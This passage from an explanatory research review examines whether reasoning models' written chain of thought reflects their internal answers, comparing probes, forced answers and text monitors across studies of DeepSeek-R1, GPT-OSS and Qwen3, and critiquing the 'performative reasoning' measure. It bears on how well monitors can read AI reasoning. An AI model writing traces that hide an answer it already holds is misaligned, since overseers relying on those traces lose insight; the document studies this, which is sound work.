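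The logit lens can also miss an answer the model has already reached. On one mathematics problem, Qwen2.5-14B wrote an inequality whose right-hand side was 16, the correct answer, while the lens showed a probability of 0.00 for that answer. One step later, the model stated that the minimum was 16, and the probability rose to 1.00. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the lens may be detecting the answer token here rather than knowledge of the solution.

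The researchers checked the lens against other tools. A trained version of the same technique gave the same yes/no reading on at least 99% of steps in four trials, and a different method called Patchscopes agreed on about 75%. They also removed the answer's direction from the model's internal state, which switched up to 55% of answers between correct and incorrect. The 55% figure comes from only 20 questions, at the most effective of the four strengths they tried, and some outputs collapsed into repeated fragments of a word. The internal signal appears to affect the answer, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

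The matched pairs show no consistent effect of distillation on agreement. The last column gives each difference recalculated without the test on which the pair differed most.

| Size | Qwen2.5 | R1-distilled | Difference | Difference without the most extreme test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.724 | 0.719 | −0.005 | +0.010 |
| 14 billion | 0.501 | 0.557 | +0.056 | +0.001 |
| 32 billion | 0.663 | 0.557 | −0.106 | −0.012 |

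At 32 billion parameters, nearly all of the drop comes from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, where agreement falls from 0.897 to 0.231. Four of the nine models score about 0.9 on this test and the other five score between 0.13 and 0.25, with no link to size or training. For example, Qwen2.5-14B is in the low group even though the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions are in the high one. This split may come from how the measure handles particular answer formats.

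Individual tests show larger and more consistent differences, but in opposite directions. On ProsQA, which involves finding a path through a network of linked concepts, distillation raised agreement at every size, by up to 0.285. On a set of logical ordering puzzles, it lowered agreement at every size, by up to 0.289.

### A change in the kinds of mismatch

Li and colleagues also sorted the mismatched steps into five overlapping kinds, and the two 32-billion-parameter models differ more clearly in this breakdown. "Confabulated" steps, in which the internal probability changes by less than 0.02, made up 57.6% of all mismatches in Qwen2.5-32B and 37.4% in the distilled model. "Contradictory states", in which the internal reading and the text check disagree with high confidence, made up 7.1% and 28.9%, respectively.

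In raw counts, confabulated steps fell only from 10,096 to 9,674, while contradictory states rose sixfold, from 1,246 to 7,480, and total mismatches grew by almost half. The distilled model therefore wrote nearly as many steps that left its internal answer unchanged, and added many confident disagreements. The unusual MMLU-Pro result may also account for part of this increase, since such a large drop in agreement on 300 questions means many extra mismatches.

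The word "contradictory" is also stronger than the definition. If the model internally favours the correct answer before it appears in the trace, that counts as a disagreement, even though the text contradicts nothing. Scores for contradictory states were strongly correlated (0.94) with scores for committing to the answer early, so the increase could mean that the distilled model more often had the right answer well before writing it down. That would differ from Lewis-Lim and colleagues' account, in which distilled models reach their answers late.

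One distilled trace fits this interpretation. On a ProsQA question, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's internal probability for the correct answer passed 0.8 at the first step, and the model then wrote more than 30 further steps tracing the path. Across ProsQA, its accuracy was 98.3%, but its internal probabilities and its text agreed on only a third of steps. The models Li and colleagues tested without a trace got almost none of these questions right. Internal probabilities may therefore favor the correct option early on a task where direct answers still fail, which is one more reason not to treat the two measurements as interchangeable.

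Li and colleagues also found that agreement tended to be lower where traces improved accuracy more (a correlation of −0.42 over 35 combinations of model and test). Without ProsQA, the correlation is +0.09, so the pattern may not extend beyond planning tasks like ProsQA.

### Cutting and replacing the unchanged steps

The internal readings suggest that many steps contribute nothing to the answer. Li and colleagues tested this directly, again using truncation. They took 2,088 traces in which only the detector for confabulated steps had fired, cut each at one of those steps, and forced an answer. For comparison, they also cut each trace one or two steps away and at a random point. They recorded whether each forced answer was correct, so this test measures accuracy, not agreement with the full-trace answer.

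Cutting at the chosen step gave 7.8 points higher accuracy than cutting at random and 2.8 points higher than cutting nearby. The random cut is a weak comparison because it can fall before the model has worked anything out. The 2.8-point gain may also be inflated, because the researchers chose the confabulated step in each trace where the internal probability of the correct answer was highest, and a forced answer is more likely to be correct there.

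The effect also depended on the task. Compared with a nearby cut, accuracy was about 8 points higher on each of two sets of puzzles, one about ordering items and one about tracking swapped objects. It was essentially the same on the MATH-500 mathematics problems and on GPQA. On PrOntoQA, a test of chained logical deductions, it was 4.5 points lower, although that could be chance.

The second check kept the rest of the trace intact. In 1,733 traces, the researchers replaced the text of a confabulated step with text of the same length from a different question, then asked for the answer. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points, indistinguishable from zero. Replacing a nearby step or a random one lowered accuracy by about 2 points. PrOntoQA was again the exception, where replacing the confabulated step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points.

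This is better evidence that the chosen steps matter less than others, because the rest of the trace stays in the model's context. But the difference is small, and removing any single step did little harm, presumably because the remaining steps still contained most of the reasoning and often the answer. Both checks also pool instruction-tuned and distilled models, so they provide little evidence on whether distillation changes how common such steps are.

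### Other tests of reinforcement learning

Two studies that used other methods come to opposite conclusions about reinforcement learning. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) removed one sentence at a time from the traces of 16 models and counted how often the answer changed. For OpenAI's o4-mini, 74 to 88% of removals changed the answer on five of six tests. They conclude that reinforcement learning is what makes reasoning steps matter, but their evidence has serious problems. The models they call DeepSeek-R1 are distilled ones, with no reinforcement learning of their own, and they classed Grok-4's reasoning mode as not RL-trained because of how it behaved. On a test with two options, o4-mini gave its original answer 1.6% of the time when it saw only one sentence of its trace, whereas guessing would match that answer about 50% of the time. The program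 that extracts the answers probably often found none. Fixing a similar fault had already lowered one result for Claude from 73% to 3.5%.

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) planted a plausible but wrong argument at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. A model passed if the argument changed its reasoning or its answer, and if its reasoning and answer stayed consistent or it explained the departure. Adding reinforcement learning after training on demonstrations lowered the pass rate from 60% to 46% for MiMo-7B and from 61% to 51% for Olmo-3-7B. Reinforcement learning made almost no difference when applied directly to the MiMo base model. OpenAI's o3 judged the outputs and closely matched human annotators, so these results deserve more weight. But a model also fails if it silently drops the planted error and answers correctly, so a lower pass rate doesn't show that a model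 depends less on reasoning it wrote itself.

The literature still lacks a full set of truncation curves for one base model trained with and without reinforcement learning, using the same questions, cuts and answer prompt. Researchers could already produce one, because the MiMo and Olmo versions that Han and colleagues tested are public.

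## DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS on easy and hard questions

A truncation curve shows when a model can already give its eventual answer, but not whether someone reading the trace could have known that answer by then. Boppana and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire and Harvard University, measured both in a study released in March 2026 and presented at ICML that year. They tested two large RL-trained models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 (an updated R1 with 671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.

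The easier of their two tests was MMLU-Redux, a version of the MMLU exam questions that annotators had checked for errors. Removing the flagged questions left 5,280 of the original 5,700. The harder test was GPQA-Diamond, a more difficult 198-question subset of GPQA. MMLU questions mostly require recall, while GPQA questions usually need several linked steps. Every question in both tests has four options.

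### Three ways to predict the answer

At each point in a trace, Boppana and colleagues predicted the model's final answer in three ways and scored each prediction against the answer the model gave after the full trace.

The first prediction was a forced answer. It uses every layer of the network and a little extra computation, because the model processes the tokens that end its reasoning before it picks a letter.

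The second came from their probe, known as an attention probe, which reads a single layer and doesn't run the model any further. If *h*ₜ is the activation at token *t*, the probe computes:

weight of token *t* = exp(*q* · *h*ₜ) / Σₛ exp(*q* · *h*ₛ)

option scores = Σₜ (weight of token *t*) × *V h*ₜ

The probe learns the vector *q* and the matrix *V*. The first line gives each token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. In the second line, *V* turns each token's activation into four scores, one per option, and the probe takes the weighted sum of these scores across tokens. A softmax then converts the totals into probabilities. The researchers trained the probe on traces cut at random lengths so that it would work at any point in a trace. They trained one probe for each layer and reported the best.

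The third prediction came from another language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the question, the options and the trace so far but had no access to activations. This text monitor had to name the option the reasoning model seemed likely to choose, or reply "N/A" if the text didn't yet indicate one.

A simpler, linear probe applies the scoring step to the activation of only one token. Averaged over all positions in DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces, it predicted the final answer 31.9% of the time, compared with 88.0% for the attention probe and about 28% for chance. Boppana and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't keep its answer available at every token. A token in the middle of a calculation may carry little beyond what the model needs for the next few words, so a probe has to find the tokens that do carry the answer.

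Linear probes can work when the position is fixed. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* trained them on activations from instruction-tuned models, always at the last token before the trace. On most tasks they scored above 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Shifting the activations along the direction the probe learned also flipped many answers, so the model was probably using that information.

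### Early answers on MMLU, later ones on GPQA

On MMLU, forced answers and probes predicted both models' final answers well from the start of the trace. The probes already beat chance while the models were still processing the question. The text monitor was much less accurate at first but caught up as the trace went on. For example, in DeepSeek-R1's trace for a question about the term "New World Order", the probe gave option B a probability above 90% before the reasoning began. That probability didn't change as the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

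On GPQA-Diamond, all three predictions started around chance, or slightly above it for DeepSeek-R1, and rose at similar rates, with forced answers and probes slightly ahead. At the beginning of DeepSeek-R1's traces, the forced answer and the probe were both wrong on about 40% of questions, whereas two unrelated guesses would both be wrong on about 56% (0.75 × 0.75). The model therefore seems to have had its eventual answer early for some of the hard questions too.

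The GPQA probe results need some caution because the researchers trained the probes on MMLU and applied them to GPQA unchanged. On average over the whole trace, the probes predicted 67.8% of DeepSeek-R1's answers and 50.7% of GPT-OSS's. Further training on about 20 GPQA questions made almost no difference, but so few examples may not be enough to adapt a probe. Forced answering needs no training and shows the same contrast between MMLU and GPQA, so poor transfer can't be the main explanation for that contrast.

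The contrast fits the earlier evidence that models depend most on their traces for questions they answer poorly without them. It also fits Korbak and colleagues' argument about serial computation. But MMLU and GPQA differ in subject matter as well as difficulty, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of difficulty. Sorting the questions within one test by how often the model gets them right without a trace would be a better check.

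Li and colleagues seem to disagree about difficulty. They sorted roughly 168,000 mismatches and found that 58% were "confabulated" steps, which leave the internal probability almost unchanged. This was the largest category on both easy and hard tests. But the 58% is a share of the mismatches and doesn't show how much of a typical trace comes after the answer has settled. The category can also include steps where the internal probability stays near zero although the correct answer has already appeared in the text, so a model can have many such steps on a hard question without having settled on an answer early.

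### The performativity rate

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when a model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. To measure this, they divided each trace into bins covering 5% of its length and compared the slope of the probe's (or the forced answer's) accuracy curve with the slope of the monitor's in each bin. The performativity rate is the average difference between the two slopes. They first fitted a quadratic curve to the data, mainly because GPT-OSS writes fewer steps and its results were noisy.

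| Model and test | Probe vs. monitor | Forced answer vs. monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Suppose, for example, that the accuracy of forced answers rises from 85% to 95% over a trace, while the monitor's rises from 30% to 90%. If the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1, the average slopes are 0.10 and 0.60, and the rate is their difference, 0.50. The gap between the two curves also shrinks by 0.50, from 55 percentage points to 5.

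The rate therefore measures how much the gap closes, not its size. A monitor that stayed 40 points behind throughout would give a rate of zero, even though the text never revealed what the model could already answer. DeepSeek-R1's rate of 0.010 on GPQA is evidence of genuine reasoning only because the accuracy curves also start close together.

For DeepSeek-R1, the forced-answer rate is about 50 times as high on MMLU as on GPQA. For GPT-OSS it is less than twice as high, at 0.334 on MMLU and 0.185 on GPQA. If GPT-OSS's rates work as in the example, the monitor still had a gap of 18 or 19 points to close on the hard questions, though some of that gap may be noise from the shorter traces. The evidence that hard questions produce genuine reasoning is good for DeepSeek-R1 and weaker for GPT-OSS.

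### Smaller models

The same questions should be harder for a weaker model, so its traces should matter more. Boppana and colleagues tested this on MMLU with four R1-distilled models of 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They left out GPQA because it was too hard for the smaller models, which tended to default to particular answer letters.

The gap between the probe and the monitor was smaller in the smaller models, especially in the first half of the trace. Averaged over all positions, probe accuracy was 55% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 64%, 72% and 73% in the larger ones, and 88% in the full DeepSeek-R1. The researchers conclude that smaller models need more of their reasoning to reach an answer, which agrees with the 2023 finding that the largest models changed their answers less after reasoning. However, the gap closed faster in the full DeepSeek-R1 than in the distilled models,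 so the answer appeared in its text sooner once the reasoning was under way.

The full DeepSeek-R1 is RL-trained and the other four models are distilled, so only the differences among those four can be attributed to size. The probes were also less reliable in the distilled models. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the probes for most layers failed to learn the task, possibly because training was unstable. An unreliable probe makes the gap between probe and monitor look smaller, even if the model had its answer early.

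Forced answers also fell further behind the probes in the smaller models. The probe was more accurate than the forced answer in the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models, and in the smallest the gap was wide throughout the trace. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, the two were about equally accurate in the first half of the trace, but forced answers then became less accurate while the probe did not. This drop is surprising because the model has more of its own reasoning to use at each later cut.

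Boppana and colleagues suggest that small models handle a sudden end to their thinking poorly, and that the larger two models' forced answers depend too much on their most recent calculation. Neither explanation has been tested, but both fit Lewis-Lim and colleagues' finding that distilled models answer very poorly without reasoning.

The full DeepSeek-R1 handled interruption much better. When the forced answer and the probe disagreed at the start of its MMLU traces, the forced answer was right more often. In GPT-OSS, the probe was right more often on MMLU and the forced answer was right more often on GPQA, so neither method is consistently better.

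### Backtracking and "aha" moments

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "I just realized" and appear to change course. If they did this as often when they were already sure of the answer as when they were unsure, such phrases would be poor evidence of doubt. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark three kinds of these turning points, which they call inflection points. A backtrack corrects earlier reasoning, a realization is a new insight, and a reconsideration questions what came before.

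They then separated the high-confidence traces, in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout. On MMLU, 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces and 124 of 514 GPT-OSS traces qualified. The table gives the number of inflection points per step.

| Type | DeepSeek-R1, high confidence | DeepSeek-R1, other traces | GPT-OSS, high confidence | GPT-OSS, other traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 0.015 | 0.033 | 0.043 | 0.068 |
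| Realization | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Backtrack | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.016 |
| Total | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.053 | 0.096 |

Inflection points were about twice as common in the less confident traces. DeepSeek-R1 produced one every 22 steps in those traces, compared with one every 50 in high-confidence traces. Its overall rate was 0.038 per step, which implies that high-confidence traces contained roughly 15% of all its inflection points, assuming that this rate pools the steps of every trace. These figures don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that inflection points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. The less confident group also isn't defined by large shifts, since it would include a trace in which the probe stayed at 80% throughout.

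Question difficulty could also explain the pattern. A hard question may make the model both less confident and more likely to write "wait", even if no individual "wait" marks a change in its answer. To test for a closer link, the researchers looked for probe shifts, which are changes of at least 20% in the top option's probability from one step to the next. They checked whether an inflection point followed each shift within ten steps, and whether shifts followed inflection points.

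The results were inconsistent. In DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces, reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift as in stretches without one, which suggests that the text reflected a change that had already happened. This didn't hold on GPQA. For GPT-OSS on MMLU, a reconsideration followed 59% of shifts and appeared in 35% of stretches without one, but on GPQA the relationship was reversed. Inflection points also seemed to come before shifts in GPT-OSS on both tests. Changing the window or the size needed to count as a shift altered the trends substantially, and Boppana and colleagues conclude that there is no simple rule about whether inflection points or shifts come first.

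Even a genuine change of course may not help. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that mid-trace shifts were rare and that traces containing them were generally less accurate. More strictly defined "aha" moments hardly ever occurred. These findings are compatible with genuine doubt, although the title suggests that the apparent insight is false. If models change course mainly when their uncertainty is high, those traces will be less accurate whether or not the change helped.

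### Is "performative" the right word?

Boppana and colleagues write in their summary that "performative", though it suggests a show put on for an audience, is meant to describe a mismatch between the text and the model's internal state, not to accuse the models of deception. They attribute the mismatch to reinforcement learning, which mainly rewards correct answers and doesn't reward a model for announcing its answer early or keeping its trace short. They draw on the philosopher Paul Grice, who described conversation as a cooperative activity in which speakers give as much information as the listener needs. A monitor reads the trace as if the model were cooperating in this way, but the training doesn't require it to.

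Part of the measured mismatch comes from the monitor's instructions. Boppana and colleagues told Gemini not to solve the question itself, to treat a discussion of the options as neutral, and to reply "N/A" rather than guess early. Many traces begin by discussing the options, so the monitor will usually have no prediction at that stage, but the forced answer and the probe always give a letter. If "N/A" counts as a wrong prediction, the monitor can score below chance. On an easy question, a monitor allowed to use its own knowledge could often have predicted the model's answer before reading any of the trace, by answering the question correctly itself.

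The monitor's caution can't produce the contrast between MMLU and GPQA by itself, since the monitor had the same instructions for both. But it does inflate the gap on MMLU, where the monitor can miss an early answer. The forced answers are more reliable evidence because the monitor doesn't affect them. DeepSeek-R1's truncation curve is high from the start on MMLU and climbs from a low level on GPQA.

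The probe has another advantage over the monitor because it was trained on thousands of examples, while Gemini had only a prompt. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared probes, prompted language models and a simple text-only classifier, trained on word frequencies in the trace, on nine prediction tasks. On the seven main tasks, both the probes and the classifier did better on average than the prompted models. When the task was to predict whether Qwen3-32B was about to stop reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered yes for nearly every trace in some versions of the test, while the probes did well. A gap between a probe and a prompted reader therefore doesn't prove that the information is missing from the text. Training a text-only classifier on the same MMLU traces as the attention probe would show how much of the gap remains.

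### Whether a readable answer is a decision

A high probe reading for an option may also mean that the model is about to mention it, rather than that the model will eventually choose it. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained separate probes to predict the final answer and the next option the model would mention. They tested Qwen3.5-4B on an artificial reasoning task, just before it first named a wrong option. The probes identified that option 96.6% of the time but the final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to the chance rate of 18.6%.

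This probably doesn't explain the MMLU result. The same researchers tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU with an attention probe like the one in *Reasoning Theater*, and the final answer was much easier to read than the next option mentioned. The probe beat always guessing the most common letter by 40 points even before the trace had referred to any option by letter. On the 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the probe gave the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5%, so it was not just solving the questions.

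An earlier probe of a 7-billion-parameter R1-distilled model had failed to find early answers. A quarter of the way through the trace, it was right 29.4% of the time, compared with 26.7% for always guessing the most common letter. But it used only the latest 64 tokens, so it could have missed an answer that was readable from earlier ones. The Qwen3-8B result is evidence that another model's answers can be read early, but Han and colleagues stress that it doesn't show when the model committed to its answer.

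### Knowing an answer and checking it

A model can also have a reason to continue after it has an answer. A person who is 90% sure of a sum may add it up again without putting on a performance. Boppana and colleagues accept that it may be rational for a confident model to keep reasoning if only accuracy matters. When they stopped DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces at 95% probe confidence, the model kept about 97% of its original accuracy.

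Much of this checking achieves little. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that the text eight reasoning models wrote after their first candidate answer used 16.8 to 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5%. Most of this text confirmed the answer already given, and the models wrote more of it on easier problems. Ivanova and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a Qwen model checked its answer to a counting problem 13 times without changing it. The model had already written that answer, so the checking didn't conceal it, and "redundant" would describe the trace better than "performative".

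An example in *Reasoning Theater* shows why the label is hard to apply to an unfinished trace. DeepSeek-R1 had to predict the output of a short piece of Python code. The probe initially predicted option B, reaching 90% confidence after the model had considered every option. At step 38 the model identified the question as being about Python 3, where the rules differ from Python 2, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed to another answer. Boppana and colleagues present this as genuine reasoning. Yet just before step 38, the model had a confident internal answer and was still writing, much as it did on the "New World Order" question, and only the later change of answer distinguishes the two cases.

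## Answer changes sentence by sentence in Qwen3 and GPT-OSS

In a study published in April 2026, Datta and colleagues forced an answer after every sentence and counted how often each trace changed its answer, which an averaged truncation curve doesn't show. They tested four of Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

The models worked on four kinds of task. The 1,000 multiple-choice questions came from MMLU-Pro, each reduced to the correct option and three others. The 500 numeric questions were mathematics problems with single-token answers. In 1,000 search tasks the model wrote a query for a search tool, and in 1,000 tool-choice tasks it picked one tool from a list.

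### Switches, flips and smoothing

The forced answers from one trace, in order, form its answer trajectory, *A*₀, *A*₁, …, *A*ₙ. A switch occurs wherever two neighbouring answers differ. The last-switch index is

*t*\* = the largest *i* for which *A*ᵢ ≠ *A*ᵢ₊₁

and the answer settles at the next reading, *t*\* + 1. For a trace with no switches, Datta and colleagues set *t*\* to −1, which puts the settling point at *A*₀, before any reasoning.

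Suppose a trace of nine sentences gives the ten forced answers in the table below. The answer switches four times, the last time from *A*₄ to *A*₅, so it settles at the sixth forced answer, with five of the nine sentences kept.

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Forced answer | D | C | D | C | C | D | D | D | D | D |
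| Smoothed, *k* = 2 | D | D | D | D | C | C | D | D | D | D |
| Smoothed, *k* = 3 | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D |

Many switches reverse almost immediately. Datta and colleagues count a transient flip whenever the answer changes and returns to its earlier value after at most three readings. The example has three overlapping flips: D–C–D, C–D–C and D–C–C–D.

The researchers remove such flips with hold-for-*k* smoothing, which accepts a new answer only once it has appeared in *k* readings in a row and keeps the previous accepted answer until then. With *k* = 2, the example has two switches instead of four, and it settles one reading later because a second reading must confirm a real change. With *k* = 3, it never switches.

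Smoothing can also erase a real change. If the answer is D until a trace's last sentence and C after it, smoothing with *k* = 3 records D throughout, although the model's answer was C. Traces often state their conclusion at the end, so some traces that show no switch after smoothing may have changed answer in the final sentences.

### Different definitions of reaching an answer

In the example, the forced answer first matches the final answer at reading 1 and settles at reading 6. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) use a definition based on the largest jump in confidence. If the model's confidence in its top option stayed near 60% through reading 8 and rose to 92% at reading 9, that definition would give reading 9. All three readings are reasonable answers to when the model reached D.

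A first match tends to come too early. A model guessing independently among four options would match its eventual answer at least once in ten readings 94% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰). In *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) use a stricter criterion. They let the model continue reasoning from each cut eight times and find the earliest cut at which enough continuations, usually six, reach the correct answer. For Qwen3-32B on the MATH-500 mathematics problems, this cut came on average a quarter of the way through the trace. But the share of successful continuations later fell, from 81% at the halfway point to 68% near the end, so a trace can meet this criterion and later fail it.

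The last switch tends to come later than the point where the model settles on its answer, because a single stray reading can move it. For example, if a model has its answer from the start of a 100-sentence trace but gives a stray answer at 2% of readings, about half of its traces would have a stray answer in the last 34 readings. In those traces, the model would seem to settle only in the final third. Reading the answer after every sentence makes this error more likely than reading it at a few cuts.

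Datta and colleagues use the last switch in the answer, as did Liu and Wang (2025) in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*. *Settle* (2026) and Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, also require the answer to be correct from that point on. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) requires the answer to match the eventual one, lead the alternatives by a sufficient margin and not flip later, all before the text states the answer.

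None of these definitions appears in the two studies that provided most of the earlier curves. Boppana and colleagues averaged forced answers by position in the trace and did not find a settling point for each trace. Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared the answers before and after reasoning, which would show no change in the example because it begins and ends with D. A truncation curve counts an answer that matches the final one even if the answer changes again later in the trace, so at any cut the share of answers that have settled can be lower than the curve but never higher.

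The first-match and last-switch definitions can give very different results. Dalton tested three training stages of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on sums of four- and six-digit numbers. The models could often give the correct total before any reasoning, but accuracy fell sharply once the trace began and recovered only near the end. Halfway through, at most 18.8% of trajectories were correct and stayed correct, for any pairing of the stage that wrote the trace with the stage that answered. A first-match definition would place many of these answers at the start, while the last switch places them near the end. Dalton warns against reading the dip as a loss of knowledge, because a model interrupted in the middle of a sum may report the column it was working on.

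Requiring several readings to agree doesn't remove the problem. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (Mo, Zhao and Geng, 2026) took a reading every 64 tokens in 1,500 traces from the 7-billion-parameter R1-distilled Qwen model, and looked for the first three consecutive readings with the same answer (readings 6 to 8 in the example). In 736 of the traces, those three readings agreed on an answer that changed later in the trace. Smoothing with *k* = 3 also requires three matching readings in a row, so a smoothed switch isn't necessarily a decision either.

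### Results by task

The next table gives the results for Qwen3-4B. Arrows run from the raw trajectories to the smoothed ones.

| Task | Traces that never switch | Switches per trace | Flips per trace | Tokens after last switch | Share of tokens after last switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 58.6 → 67.0% | 3.59 → 0.61 | 2.02 | 555 → 867 | 35.7 → 43.1% |
| Numeric answers | 19.4 → 23.5% | 7.15 → 1.64 | 3.40 | 847 → 1,193 | 42.6 → 51.8% |
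| Search queries | 53.5 → 63.0% | 0.85 → 0.41 | 0.26 | 148 → 107 | 64.7 → 44.7% |
| Tool choice | 97.7 → 98.8% | 0.21 → 0.02 | 0.14 | 647 → 856 | 41.3 → 56.6% |

The tasks differ mainly in whether a trace switches answers at all. Dividing the average number of switches by the share of traces that switch gives about nine switches per switching trace on multiple choice, numeric answers and tool choice, and about two on search queries. The smoothed trajectories average about two switches or fewer, which fits Datta and colleagues' statement that traces which change their answer usually do so only a few times. The raw trajectories do not fit it.

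Model size made no consistent difference. On multiple choice, 50.5% of raw traces never switched answers for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, compared with 55.4% for the 14-billion one and 67.9% for the 30-billion one. The largest model also had the most stable numeric answers, but 69% of its numeric traces still switched.

### Switches caused by the measurement

Some of these switches come from sampling the forced answers at a temperature of 0.6, which leaves some randomness in the choice of tokens. This can't affect the multiple-choice or numeric results, because there the researchers recorded the most probable option or token. It can affect search queries, which the model wrote out in full by sampling, and perhaps tool choice. Two queries sampled at the same cut may differ enough to count as a switch. Sampling several queries at each cut would show how often this happens.

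The rule for comparing queries can also miss changes. Datta and colleagues convert each query into a vector and treat two neighbouring queries as equal if their cosine similarity is at least 0.9, or an angle of at most about 26 degrees. After two such steps, the first and third queries can be about 52 degrees apart, with a similarity of only 0.62. A query could therefore change substantially over several sentences without a recorded switch.

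On multiple choice and numeric answers, near-ties are a more likely source of noise. If two options stand at 41% and 40%, a tiny shift reverses their order and counts as a switch. The wording of the request also affects the answer. Mo and colleagues asked for an answer at the same cuts in two wordings, using Qwen3-8B and the 7-billion-parameter distilled model on three mathematics tests. The two answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace and 16% of the time in the final third. Both wordings produced correct answers about equally often, so neither was simply defective. An early forced answer on a mathematics problem seems to depend heavily on the wording of the request, and many early flips may mean little.

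### The 32% headline

Datta and colleagues report in their abstract that Qwen3-4B's answers change in only 32% of queries, averaged across all datasets. This figure depends on the smoothing and the mix of tasks. After smoothing, answers changed on 33% of multiple-choice questions, 76.5% of numeric questions, 37% of search tasks and 1.2% of tool-choice tasks. Weighting these by the number of traces gives about 31%, close to the published 32%. Without smoothing, the trajectories give 37%.

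This average doesn't describe any single task well, except perhaps multiple choice. Roughly three quarters of numeric answers changed even after smoothing, but numeric questions make up only a seventh of the sample. Tool-choice questions make up twice that share, and their answers almost never changed. Excluding them raises the smoothed average to 43%. With a different set of tasks, the same model could have averaged almost anywhere between 1% and 77%.

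The tool-choice result may also have a simple explanation. If the user's request plainly matches one tool on the list, the model has nothing to work out, and its first answer will stay the same regardless of what the trace contains.

### Tokens after the last switch

The abstract's other main figure is that Qwen3-4B writes 760 more tokens, on average, after its answer last switches. Datta and colleagues calculate this number for each trace as

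tokens after last switch = all tokens in the trace − tokens up to reading *t*\* + 1

If a trace never switches, *t*\* + 1 is 0 and the formula counts the entire trace. The averages in the table can't include such traces, however. On tool choice, 97.7% of raw traces never switch, so the share of tokens after the last switch would be close to 100% if they were included in full, or around 1% if they were counted as zero. The published share is 41.3%. The 35.7% on multiple choice must then also describe only the 41.4% of traces that switched.

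Omitting the traces that never switch answers understates early settling by the study's own definition. If the published shares are averages over traces, adding those traces back, with all of their tokens counted, raises the raw share from 35.7% to about 73% on multiple choice and from 42.6% to about 54% on numeric answers.

It also means that the abstract's two figures describe different groups. The 32% covers all queries, while the 760 tokens cover only traces whose answer changed. The 760 appears to be a plain average of the four smoothed task results, which comes to 756. Tool choice would then get a quarter of the weight, although only about 12 of its 1,000 traces switched. Weighting each task by its number of switching traces gives about 724, so the averaging method makes little difference.

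Smoothing changes both which traces enter the average and where their answers settle. On search queries, the share of the trace after the last switch fell from 64.7% to 44.7%, while it rose on the other three tasks. Smoothing probably removed search traces whose only changes were early and brief. Waiting for confirmation also takes up a larger share of a search trace, which averages only about 230 tokens.

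For numeric answers, *Settle* reports that 87.8% of Qwen3-4B's traces on MATH-500 had an early point after which every reading of the answer was correct. The median point was 21% of the way through the trace. Datta and colleagues' raw figures put the average settling point at about 46%, if traces that never switched answers are counted as settled at the start. A median is less sensitive than an average to a few very late traces, and the 21% excludes traces that never settled on a correct answer. Some of the remaining gap may come from how often each study read the answer.

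### GPT-OSS at two effort levels

Developers can set GPT-OSS's reasoning effort. Datta and colleagues ran the 20-billion-parameter version at medium and high effort, which shows what happens to the answers when the same model writes longer traces. In the raw results below, arrows run from medium to high effort.

| Task | Traces that never switch | Switches per trace | Tokens after last switch | Share of tokens after last switch |
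|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 50.3 → 56.1% | 2.91 → 2.16 | 284 → 584 | 35.7 → 47.0% |
| Numeric answers | 8.0 → 9.9% | 13.83 → 13.02 | 307 → 824 | 25.4 → 39.5% |
| Search queries | 88.4 → 74.7% | 0.17 → 0.55 | 9 → 37 | 15.5 → 19.4% |
| Tool choice | 93.0 → 87.3% | 0.31 → 0.79 | 170 → 577 | 49.6 → 53.1% |

The token counts and shares imply that switching traces on numeric answers grew from about 1,210 to 2,085 tokens, and that roughly 520 of the 875 or so extra tokens came after the last switch. On multiple choice, about 300 of some 450 extra tokens came after the last switch. More than half of the added reasoning therefore came after the answer had settled, although the model also took longer to settle. These estimates are rough because the published shares may be averages over traces and different questions may have switched at each level.

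Higher effort made search queries and tool choices switch more often, but not numeric answers. Some of the increase for search queries may come from sampling, since a longer trace has more readings and each one can differ by chance.

### Harder questions

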